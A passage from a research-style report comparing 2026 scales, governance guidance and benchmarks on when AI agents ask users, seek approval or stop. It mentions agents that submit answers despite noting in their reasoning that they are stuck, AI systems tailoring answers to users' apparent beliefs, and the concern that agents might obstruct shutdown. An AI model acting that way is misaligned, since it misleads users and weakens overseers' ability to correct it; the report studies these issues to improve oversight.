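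Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure the user involvement "requested by an agent", but in their procedure the evaluator increases the help. The best fix would be to make the user available from the start and have them respond only when the agent contacts them. The agent's requests would then determine its level, and a separate run without a user would show how well it works alone.

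Agent A asks about key choices, so it would then be at level 3, with an unaided score of 85%. Agent B would be at level 4 if it requested approval for consequential actions. If it requested nothing, it would behave like a level 5 agent with an unaided score of 60%, which accurately describes an agent that acts alone and often fails. The evaluator would still have to check whether Agent B has a way to ask that the tasks never prompted it to use.

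The tasks would also need to leave out some necessary information. If a benchmark supplies all of it, an agent has little reason to ask anything, so an agent that judges well when to ask would look the same as one that never asks.

Even then, the level wouldn't show whether the questions were good. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks lack something that only the user knows. Agent A asks in 40 tasks, including all 30 with a gap. Agent C also asks in 40 tasks but picks them at random, so on average it covers only 12 of the gaps. Let $Q$ be the set of tasks in which an agent asks and $G$ the set with a gap. Two simple measures distinguish these agents:

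$$\text{share of gaps covered} = \frac{|Q \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{share of questions needed} = \frac{|Q \cap G|}{|Q|}$$

Agent A covers 100% of the gaps, and 75% of its questions are necessary. Agent C covers 40% of the gaps, and 30% of its questions are necessary. Both could be at level 3, but only agent A consults productively.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, came close to this repair. They turned Feng's five levels into written instructions for agents in a simulated supply chain and gave the agents a tool for consulting a user. If $N$ is the number of tasks, $N_I$ the number that the agent created itself and $N_C$ the number that involved consultation, the autonomy score is

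$$AS = w_1\frac{N_I}{N} + w_2\left(1 - \frac{N_C}{N}\right)$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1. The score depends on how often the agent actually consults, so a capable agent that chooses to ask no longer looks the same as one that doesn't. But every consultation lowers it. With equal weights, and if agents A and C each created 80 of their 100 tasks, both would score 0.70. An agent that never asked would score 0.90. Trumpler and colleagues write that consultation doesn't reduce a system's ability to carry out work, and they don't present the score as a measure of how good its decisions are.

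Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep enough stock without paying for too much. Across 240 runs, scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the results for the factory and the wholesaler were not statistically significant. They suggest that companies close to the customer may benefit from more human oversight.

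The experiment can't really test that suggestion, because the simulated user approved every request. A question never produced new information or prevented a bad order, so asking at the right moment had no advantage. The experiment shows that software can record consultation automatically, but it provides little evidence about the value of consulting.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) handles necessary questions differently. It has a language model rate the agent's autonomy from a record of its work, with instructions not to penalise essential clarification questions, such as a request for a value that only the user knows. The rating falls only when the user has to steer the agent unnecessarily, for example by correcting the order of its steps. Agent A would lose little or nothing for its 30 necessary questions. An agent that guessed wrongly and needed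 correction would lose more, so this method can reward asking at the right time. However, the rating depends on which questions the language model classes as essential.

### Reading autonomy from code

An evaluator can also inspect an agent's code without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues inspected the code that connects a model to its tools and its user. Inspection costs little, can't cause harm during the test, and could in principle cover many agents.

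They rated applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two attributes, the actions an agent can take and the environment it works in, concern its impact. The other three concern oversight: how the agents in a system interact, how they involve a human and how well people can observe them.

The main evidence about human involvement is a setting with three values. With "always", the agent seeks human input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it reaches a command to stop. With "never", it doesn't wait for input. Cihon and colleagues treat "always" as lower autonomy than "never".

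Three researchers rated ten applications, putting seven in the highest category for human involvement, one in the middle and two in the lowest. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on what actions the agents could take. Ten applications from one framework are enough to show that the method is workable, but not how well it would work on other agents.

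Like an approval gate, the setting shows when the software will ask for human input, but not whether the model can recognise a good reason to ask. A system can also have one agent that talks to the user while many others work without human input. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one component that involves a human and others that don't, but the raters put Dream Team in the highest category and GraphRAG in the lowest.

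Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection misses how agents adjust to their users. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on the actions involved. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check. Code inspection and testing with a standby user would work well together, since the code can show whether an agent has a way to reach its user and the test can show how the agent uses it.

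### Separating ability from permission

Several frameworks from 2026 deal with the mismatch between ability and design by rating the two separately. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe one for the oil company ExxonMobil in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They say Feng's scale sets out human roles clearly but object that it has no procedure for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of giving it more autonomy.

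The framework has five capability levels, C1 to C5, and five levels of allowed autonomy, A1 to A5. Reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. A C4 system, for example, can have at most A4 autonomy. They then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person starts every task, the developers have to redesign the system.

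One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job from a general request, so reviewers rated it C4. Because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, they limited it to A3, where a person supervises the work and approves consequential actions. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It has C3 abilities but works at A2, where it can only advise, because a wrong decision about equipment underground may be impossible to reverse.

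Under this framework, agent A could have a high capability rating and a lower allowed level, so its readiness to consult would no longer suggest a lack of ability. But it would get no credit for consulting well, because the capability levels cover perception, reasoning, planning, tool use, monitoring and adaptation, and none of their descriptions includes recognising when to ask a person.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from how independently the agent may carry it out. At level A2, an agent may act only after a person or an equivalent outside check approves. At A3, it may act alone within set limits. These levels describe rules imposed on the agent, so an agent that asks good questions can have the same level as one that asks none.

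Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng's five autonomy levels, with some changes, and add five levels of agency. An agent at the lowest agency level can only work with the text it receives, while one at the highest can make changes that are hard to undo, such as submitting an official document. They disagree with Feng and colleagues about how freely developers can set autonomy and agency. Safin and Balta argue that developers should usually limit what a more autonomous agent can do, because people have less chance to correct its mistakes.

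Safin and Balta also distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step, from escalation, in which the agent decides to stop because of what it has found. In one of their examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every email. As the sorting became more accurate, they dropped that checkpoint and had the agent send only uncertain cases to an expert. Safin and Balta place the system at level 5 when its confidence is high and at level 4 when it is low.

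This puts an agent that seldom asks at the top of the scale for most of its work. Safin and Balta can place it there because their level 5, unlike Feng's, lets the human intervene. Asking still lowers the agent's level for that case, even when asking is the right decision. Safin and Balta do treat the quality of escalation as important, and warn that overly frequent or vague requests will erode users' trust.

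### Testing the handover itself

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a different scale in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The scale is based partly on the levels for automated driving, and the paper includes tests of how well an agent hands over to a person. At tier T2, a person approves every important action. A T3 agent handles the whole task but requests help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. For example, an agent that reviews suspicious trades might close low-risk alerts and pass any with an unfamiliar pattern to a person. At T4, the agent works without approval, and the software blocks any action outside the agent's limits. If the agent can't continue, it has to reach a safe state by itself.

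The tier depends on both the agent's settings and what happens in use. If the records show that reviewers approve everything automatically, an agent configured for T2 counts as T3. Testers can check for this by inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Feng's scale has no equivalent check on whether approvers actually review what they approve.

For a T3 agent, Hsu and colleagues would assess whether it requests help at the right moments, how quickly a person responds and takes effective control, how much information the agent passes on, and what it does while it waits. Agents A and C could both be T3, but agent C would score worse on the first of these because it asks questions at random. If the assessors had set a minimum standard for handovers, a poor result could prevent the deployment from receiving a reliability profile, the document that certifies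 its tier. A good result wouldn't move the agent up to T4, because the tiers don't rank quality. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human backup is unreliable.

The table applies the report's three questions to the scales and tests in this section.

| Scale or test | Who starts the contact? | Is asking the agent's own ability? | What does asking well do to the rating? |
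|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, levels | Depends on the level | Yes, especially at level 3 | Makes level 3 work, but rules out level 5 |
| Feng and colleagues, assisted evaluation | The agent or the evaluator | Not tested separately | Nothing, if the agent can pass alone |
| Trumpler and colleagues | The agent | Yes, but its quality isn't scored | Lowers it |
| *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* | Either side | Yes | Nothing directly, but can prevent a penalty for steering |
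| Cihon and colleagues | The software | Not visible in the setting | Nothing |
| Zheng and colleagues | Depends on the allowed level | Not listed | Nothing |
| Safin and Balta | The software at a checkpoint, the agent in an escalation | Yes, for escalation | Lowers the level for that case |
| Hsu and colleagues | The agent at T3 | Yes, at T3 | Helps to confirm T3, but doesn't raise it to T4 |

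## Governance guidance on approval, asking and stopping

Scales and tests classify agents. Governments, companies and groups of researchers also publish guidance that gives different parties duties in handling them. In the case of the ownerless folder in the company's shared storage, the manager, as user, could read each request before approving it. The company's IT department, as deployer, could block deletions until someone consents. The developer could train the model to notice when a folder has no owner, and the agent could stop and ask.

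An agent can't bear legal responsibility, so a duty on the agent is an instruction to whoever trains or prompts it. It still matters whether guidance covers the agent's own behaviour or only the controls that a person uses.

### Seven practices from 2023

In their 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices as a starting point for agreed standards.

| Practice | What it involves | Who mainly acts |
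|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability | Testing whether the agent is reliable enough for the task | Deployer or user |
| Limiting actions and requiring approval | Ruling out some actions and having a person authorise others | Deployer sets the rule, user approves |
| Setting default behaviours | Giving the agent common-sense preferences, and having it ask when unsure | Developer and deployer |
| Making activity legible | Showing the user what the agent did and why | Deployer |
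| Automatic monitoring | Having a second AI system check the agent's work | Deployer or user |
| Attributability | Making it possible to trace an agent to a responsible person | No single party |
| Interruptibility | Making sure that someone can always stop the agent safely | Deployer builds the means, user stops the agent |

Shavit and colleagues recommend that a person authorise any decision too important to get wrong even rarely, such as a large, irreversible payment. The deployer has to give the user enough context to understand each request, which becomes harder as requests multiply and the user has less time for each one. Shavit and colleagues also ask how to prevent approval from becoming a "rubber stamp" and mention minimum review times as one possibility. But extra time won't help much if the request gives the reviewer too little information, such as only a folder's name.

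Deployers can also make an agent "time out" periodically until a person reviews its work and reauthorises it. This protects against agents that run for longer than anyone intended, and limits how much damage can build up before someone looks. However, because the reviews follow a fixed schedule, they don't help with any particular decision. If the storage agent times out every hour and deletes the ownerless folder after forty minutes, the review comes twenty minutes after the deletion.

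Shavit and colleagues discuss asking under default behaviours. Users rarely state all their preferences, so they want developers to give agents sensible assumptions, such as that users would rather the agent not spend their money. An agent that knows nothing about its user could choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. They also suggest training or prompting agents to request clarification when they are unsure what the user wants, especially when the answer might change what they do. Horvitz's calculation similarly implies that a question is worth asking only if some answer would change the action.

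Shavit and colleagues identify two problems with asking users questions. Frequent questions make an agent tiresome to use, and the answers may contain private information. For example, if a shopping agent asks why its user avoids sugar, the answer could reveal an illness. They add that understanding users better doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the right objective, because some AI systems tailor their answers to the user's apparent beliefs.

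Asking is therefore part of a broader practice rather than one of the seven, so it gets less attention than approval. Shavit and colleagues list open questions about which actions need approval, how much context users need and how to measure whether oversight works. They don't list similar questions about when an agent is justified in asking, how to test its judgement or what it should do if nobody replies. They also want users to be able to overrule many defaults, so a user could presumably tell an agent to stop asking.

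Shavit and colleagues advise that a user should always be able to shut an agent down, completely or for one category of action, for instance by withdrawing its access to a bank account. The agent shouldn't be able to obstruct this, and any other agents it has started should stop too. They suggest that developers or deployers might make "shut down gracefully when requested by the user" a primary goal that outranks the agent's task. They accept that this may not be feasible when an agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

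A safe shutdown takes preparation, as the example of the half-sent meeting invitations shows. A fallback prepared in advance also helps if the agent crashes. For longer jobs, cleaning up may take so much judgement that a second agent would have to do it. An agent that stops itself has the advantage of choosing the moment. It can raise its doubts about the meeting before it sends the first invitation, whereas a person may stop it after the second.

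### Pauses and checkpoints in Singapore's guidance

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under Principle 10, on human oversight, developers should build mechanisms that make agents pause and request human input. Deployers should then choose forms of oversight that match the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Under Principle 8, on interruptibility, there should be controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that a person can pause, redirect or stop the agent and the agent can't interfere.

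Under Principle 10, the agent itself pauses, but at points someone defined beforehand, so a developer could apparently follow the principle with approval gates alone.

Under Principle 10, developers should also use records of an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar progression, in which an agent moves to the next stage once it has shown that it is reliable. The agent first only gives recommendations, then shares work with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally works more freely within audited policies. The paper illustrates this with an email agent but doesn't test the framework. In the example, a person approves an email once the agent has written it, but a language model checks the activity log to determine whether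 the agent has done so, which means the approval gate depends partly on a model's judgement.

Showing that an agent is reliable takes a lot of evidence. If an agent makes no mistakes in $n$ independent and similar cases, its true error rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Sixty correct deletions without a mistake therefore rule out only error rates above about 5%, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The result also applies only to similar folders, so it doesn't cover a folder with no owner. As people remove approval gates, it matters more that the agent can recognise such a case itself.

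Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives organisations more detailed advice. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists four kinds of checkpoint that could require a person's approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
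- unusual behaviour by the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits set by the user, such as a maximum price for purchases

If the company keeps no backups, all the storage agent's deletions are irreversible and would need approval. The checkpoint for unusual behaviour seems to fit the problem of the missing owner best, but it might not apply, because deleting an old folder is normal behaviour for the agent even when the folder itself is unusual.

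IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. It says a yes or no may be enough for a simple action, but for a complex plan it may be better to let the approver edit it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason for approving or refusing.

IMDA suggests that the system refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. Refusing does little harm when the action concerns an old folder, but for the meetings in Scerri and colleagues' research, where coworkers might already be waiting in the room, doing nothing could also cause harm.

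IMDA mentions clarifying questions only briefly, in a table of sample controls. It suggests prompting the agent at the planning stage to summarise its understanding of the task and request clarification before it proceeds. This advice doesn't quite cover a question that comes up only at the sixty-first folder. The control is also weak by IMDA's own account. For higher-risk actions, it prefers rules in the software to instructions in a prompt, and in a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it warns that an agent may "forget" such instructions.

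That preference makes sense when someone can write the rule. IMDA accepts that safeguards based on a model's judgement can work best for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content. A gap in the user's instructions can be just as hard to define in advance.

### Sorting actions and checking the approvers

One of IMDA's case studies describes how the software company Dayos sorts the requests its internal IT department receives. Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic.

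| Share of requests | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix |
| 10% | Security changes | The agent doesn't act |

Engineers are not involved in the first group of requests, but a reviewer regularly audits a sample. This lets engineers focus on the requests most likely to need their attention. However, the agent sorts the requests by judging their urgency and complexity, so if it puts one in the wrong group, an engineer may never see it.

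In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles a permitted one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. It also explains complex commands in plain language, which helps with the lack of context that concerned Shavit and colleagues.

To find out whether people still read requests, IMDA suggests tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change the agent's actions. It warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping. But a low rate may also mean that the agent is making good proposals. Let $e$ be the share of proposals that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and $f$ the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The override rate is

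$$r = ed + (1-e)f$$

If a reviewer never rejects a correct proposal, a 5% override rate could mean that 10% of the agent's proposals were wrong and the reviewer caught half of them, or that 5% were wrong and the reviewer caught them all. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in twenty at random, without reading any, would have the same rate.

Response times would probably identify the random reviewer but might not distinguish the other two. Hsu and colleagues' test, in which assessors insert harmless but incorrect proposals, would distinguish all three because it measures $d$ directly. Testing whether an agent asks when it should is harder because it requires tasks with real gaps in them.

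### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under an amending regulation adopted in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems for certain listed uses, including remote biometric identification and the administration of justice. From 2 August 2028, it will also apply to high-risk AI connected with products regulated by certain other EU laws.

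If a high-risk system is already on the market when the article begins to apply, the article will generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agent that clears an office's shared storage would probably not be high-risk, but one that helps a judge assess evidence might be.

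The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, monitor it and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

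Article 14 provides for a person to stop the system. It doesn't require the system to ask questions or stop on its own initiative. An agent that reported the missing owner might still help its provider comply, because overseers must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. A clear log might serve the same purpose if someone read it in time. Because the article refers to a safe state, a provider also can't simply cut the power if that would leave a job dangerously unfinished.

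Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Awareness alone may not help much. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policy must account for people's tendency to take shortcuts. It favours Green's proposal to move towards institutional oversight, where an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system and submit it to democratic review and approval.

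Institutional review could keep an unsuitable system out of use without relying on a tired official to catch each mistake. It would help less with decisions that arise once the system is running. A committee could approve the storage agent and set conditions for its use, but someone would still have to decide what to do with the folder that has no owner.

### How developers want their models to behave

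AI developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Under these documents, asking and stopping are things the agent itself should do, and developers have to achieve that behaviour largely through training.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) distinguishes between harm caused by pursuing the wrong aim and harm caused by carrying out the right task badly. A model may pursue the wrong aim because it misunderstood the user or a third party misled it. To reduce this risk, OpenAI wants the model to identify which actions rest on its own assumptions about the user's aims and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". For mistakes in carrying out a task, OpenAI recommends other measures, such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty.

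This gives a model a more specific job than the 2023 white paper did. Looking up a folder's age takes almost no guesswork about what the manager wants, but deleting a folder with no owner means assuming the company no longer needs it.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, however, OpenAI expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in details by itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An agent can follow both instructions by filling in details that would do little harm if wrong and asking about the rest. The storage agent, for example, could choose the format of its final report but ask about the folder. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves many cases between these two to the model's judgement, so the wording alone isn't enough to judge whether an agent asks too often or too seldom.

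Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes both controls that users set and behaviour that comes from training. A user can let Claude read their calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. Since users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, Claude Code also has a Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan for the user to review, edit and approve before work begins. The user can still intervene later.

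In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic recommends that developers consider training models to "recognize their own uncertainty and surface issues to humans proactively". It describes this as an important safety property that complements approval rules and access restrictions. Anthropic thus treats good judgement about when to involve a person as a capability that developers should build, but an agent that has it would still be subject to outside controls.

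Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) requires a model to fail a task it can't complete within the rules rather than work around them. According to THE Journal, the draft also requires models to accept shutdown and ranks human control above finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the draft was published, and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

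Suppose the company forbids anyone to delete a folder without its owner's consent. The storage agent can't get consent for the ownerless folder, so under Microsoft's draft it should leave the job unfinished. That would be a failure under many of the metrics covered earlier. The agent might still finish properly by asking the manager who now has authority over the folder. Accepting shutdown is a different duty, because the person decides to stop and the agent only has to comply, so an agent could accept every shutdown without ever recognising a reason to pause.

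The table compares where the main documents place these duties. None of them ranks agents by how well they consult people. The closest equivalent to a higher rank is permission to act with fewer approvals, which the Singapore Consensus ties to performance. If performance records include the quality of an agent's questions, an agent that asks good questions could need fewer approvals.

| Guidance | Who has the main duties? | Who starts the contact? | Is asking the agent's own ability? |
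|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Developer, deployer and user | The software, the user or the agent | Yes, as a default behaviour |
| Singapore Consensus | Developer and deployer | The agent, at points set in advance | Not distinguished from an approval gate |
| IMDA | Deployer | Mostly the software | Yes, but only as a sample prompt |
| Article 14 | Provider and deployer | The person | Not listed |
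| OpenAI, *Model Spec* | Developer, through the model's behaviour | The agent, when it asks for clarification | Yes |
| Anthropic | Developer and deployer | The software, the user or the agent | Yes, as a safety property |

### Should a person approve every action?

None of these documents makes approval of every action a general rule, although IMDA lists it as one possible way to run an agent. The case for such a rule is strongest when nobody knows how reliable an agent is. Shavit and colleagues wrote that until methods for testing agents matured, deployers and users might have to rely more on practices such as human approval for high-stakes actions. One could extend this reasoning to all actions, because people who can't predict an agent's mistakes can't be sure which actions to exempt. An approval rule also works even if the agent never notices its own errors.

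Approval may have value even when it catches few mistakes. Shavit and colleagues note that a person in the loop can also serve to assign liability or preserve human dignity. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may reasonably want a person to have made the decision. This is a much stronger reason to require approval for decisions about people than for each file an agent opens.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act already contains a narrow requirement of this kind. A deployer may not act on an identification made by a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule covers only one type of consequential result, so it avoids most of the volume of requests that makes approving every action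 difficult.

Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. It found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual actions and rely more on monitoring and interruption. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits if they run with fewer interruptions, but public guidance from IMDA supports part of its argument, describing continuous oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale and linking constant approval to automation bias and alert fatigue. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has proposed sending only uncertain or higher-impact actions to human reviewers.

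Anthropic's findings show how people supervise a coding agent, but they don't show whether fewer approvals lead to fewer harmful actions. Users may stop approving each action because they have learned to supervise better or because they are tired of clicking. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review. In fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, users may move away from approving each action more slowly or in a different way.

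A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Let $d_a$ be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches when approving everything. Under selective approval, let $s$ be the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer and $d_s$ the share of those that the reviewer catches. Selective approval prevents more harmful actions when

$$s\,d_s > d_a$$

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A reviewer who has to approve every action pays little attention and catches 30% of the harmful ones, or three. If the reviewer is asked to approve only 50 actions, eight of them harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones, this selective approval stops about seven. But if only three of the 50 are harmful, it stops fewer than three. With these figures, at least a third of all the harmful actions must reach the reviewer for selective approval to do as well as approving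 every action. If the harmful actions differ in severity, missing the worst one could outweigh catching all the rest.

Opponents of universal approval therefore need a good way to select which actions people review. Software can flag payments and deletions by type, which may be enough when the type of action determines most of the risk. It won't flag a folder that has no owner unless someone has written a rule for that. Approving a plan in advance has the same weakness, since the manager can approve a plan to delete every folder older than five years before anyone knows that one has no owner. The agent therefore has to return to the manager when it finds something the plan didn't account for. A regulator that accepts selective approval on this basis would need evidence that agents do so.

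## Experiments on whether agents know when to ask

To test whether an agent asks when it should, researchers can take a task that agents already do well, remove something the agent needs, and give it a way to ask for it. Several groups built such tests in 2026. The tests differ mainly in where the gap is hidden and who decides when to ask about it.

### Removing information from a task

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, published a method in February for making such tasks in large numbers. A language model splits a complete set of instructions into pieces and sorts them by whether they describe the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which file to use) or the context. It also scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how much the task depends on it and how easily an agent could guess it. The best pieces to remove have a high

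$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The software then deletes the piece or makes it vaguer. In the shared-storage example, "delete folders that nobody has changed for five years" could become "delete folders" or "delete old folders". Pu and colleagues found that vague wording can be especially hard for agents, because they often make a confident wrong assumption about it, whereas they may notice when the piece is missing entirely.

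Next, they ran agents on each version several times to see whether the missing piece mattered. They called a version outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the results varied, and benign if all the runs reached the same successful result. They discarded versions that had turned into a different but complete task. For instance, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request for all users. They kept 285 versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office work), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) and MCP-Atlas (online tool use).

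The main score is pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in at least one of three attempts. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tasks but only 47% of the underspecified ones. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it solved 78% of them. GPT-5.2 improved from 42% to 74% and asked something in 97% of its runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything, and its score did not improve.

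Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks to asking questions. A question interrupts the user and holds up the job until the answer arrives, and too many questions reduce the user's trust in the agent. They don't quantify these drawbacks, but they do divide each model's improvement by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question.

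They also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124. It kept about two-thirds of the improvement in its score for partial progress with less than half the questions, so it seems to have dropped mostly the less useful ones. Under Horvitz's rule, an agent would also drop less useful questions when the user is busy.

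### Gaps that appear during the work

In LHAW, the gap is in the instructions from the start, whereas the agent finds the ownerless folder only after dealing with sixty others. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built tasks with this second kind of gap for *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, released in April. The benchmark has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, each with three to five blockers that human experts planted. Some blockers are missing values, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database. Others are ambiguous phrases or contradictory requirements.

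The agent can't guess the answers or find them in its files. A task could enter the benchmark only if the reference models failed it at least 95% of the time when they had no way to ask. To check that agents discover the blockers by working on the task, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the instructions for the database tasks but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

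A tool called ask_human stands in for the user. It uses a language model to compare each question with a list of the blockers. If the question is about a blocker, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

The benchmark's measure of asking, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of question precision and blocker recall. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking:

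$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an agent asks six questions in a task with four blockers, and three of the questions resolve three of the blockers. Precision is 3/6, or 0.50, recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.60. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If this agent had asked fifty questions to resolve the same three blockers, its Ask-F1 would be 0.11.

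| Model and tasks | Pass@3 with full information | Pass@3 when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
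| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These models could do most of the tasks but seldom asked for everything they needed. The pass rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks. Raising recall from 61% to 80% would increase that 36% to about 80%, so a fairly small improvement in asking can double the pass rate.

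An agent can also notice that it lacks information and still not ask. In a run of the database tasks without ask_human, Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures in which Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong aim or made something up. In nine, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The proportion was about the same when it could ask. The GPT models mostly failed earlier, by acting on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing.

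The software around a model can make as much difference as the model. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (*HiL-Dynamics*, May 2026) ran the benchmark's tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks in Codex and Opus 4.7 passed 3% in Claude Code. The same models had passed 29% and 27% in the original benchmark's research software, where they were told that a knowledgeable person was available. Adding a custom tool and firm instructions to ask raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%. Some products discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had begun to write code, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't judge when to ask.

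### What an answer is worth at different times

HiL-Bench doesn't score how early an agent asks. In May 2026, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues tested timing in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed the agent's means of asking from 84 of the LHAW tasks and instead sent it a user message with exactly the missing information at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the task's expected length. In other runs, the agent had the information from the start or never received it. They tested four models with three attempts per condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

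The table gives pass@3 as a fraction for the two benchmarks with the clearest results.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
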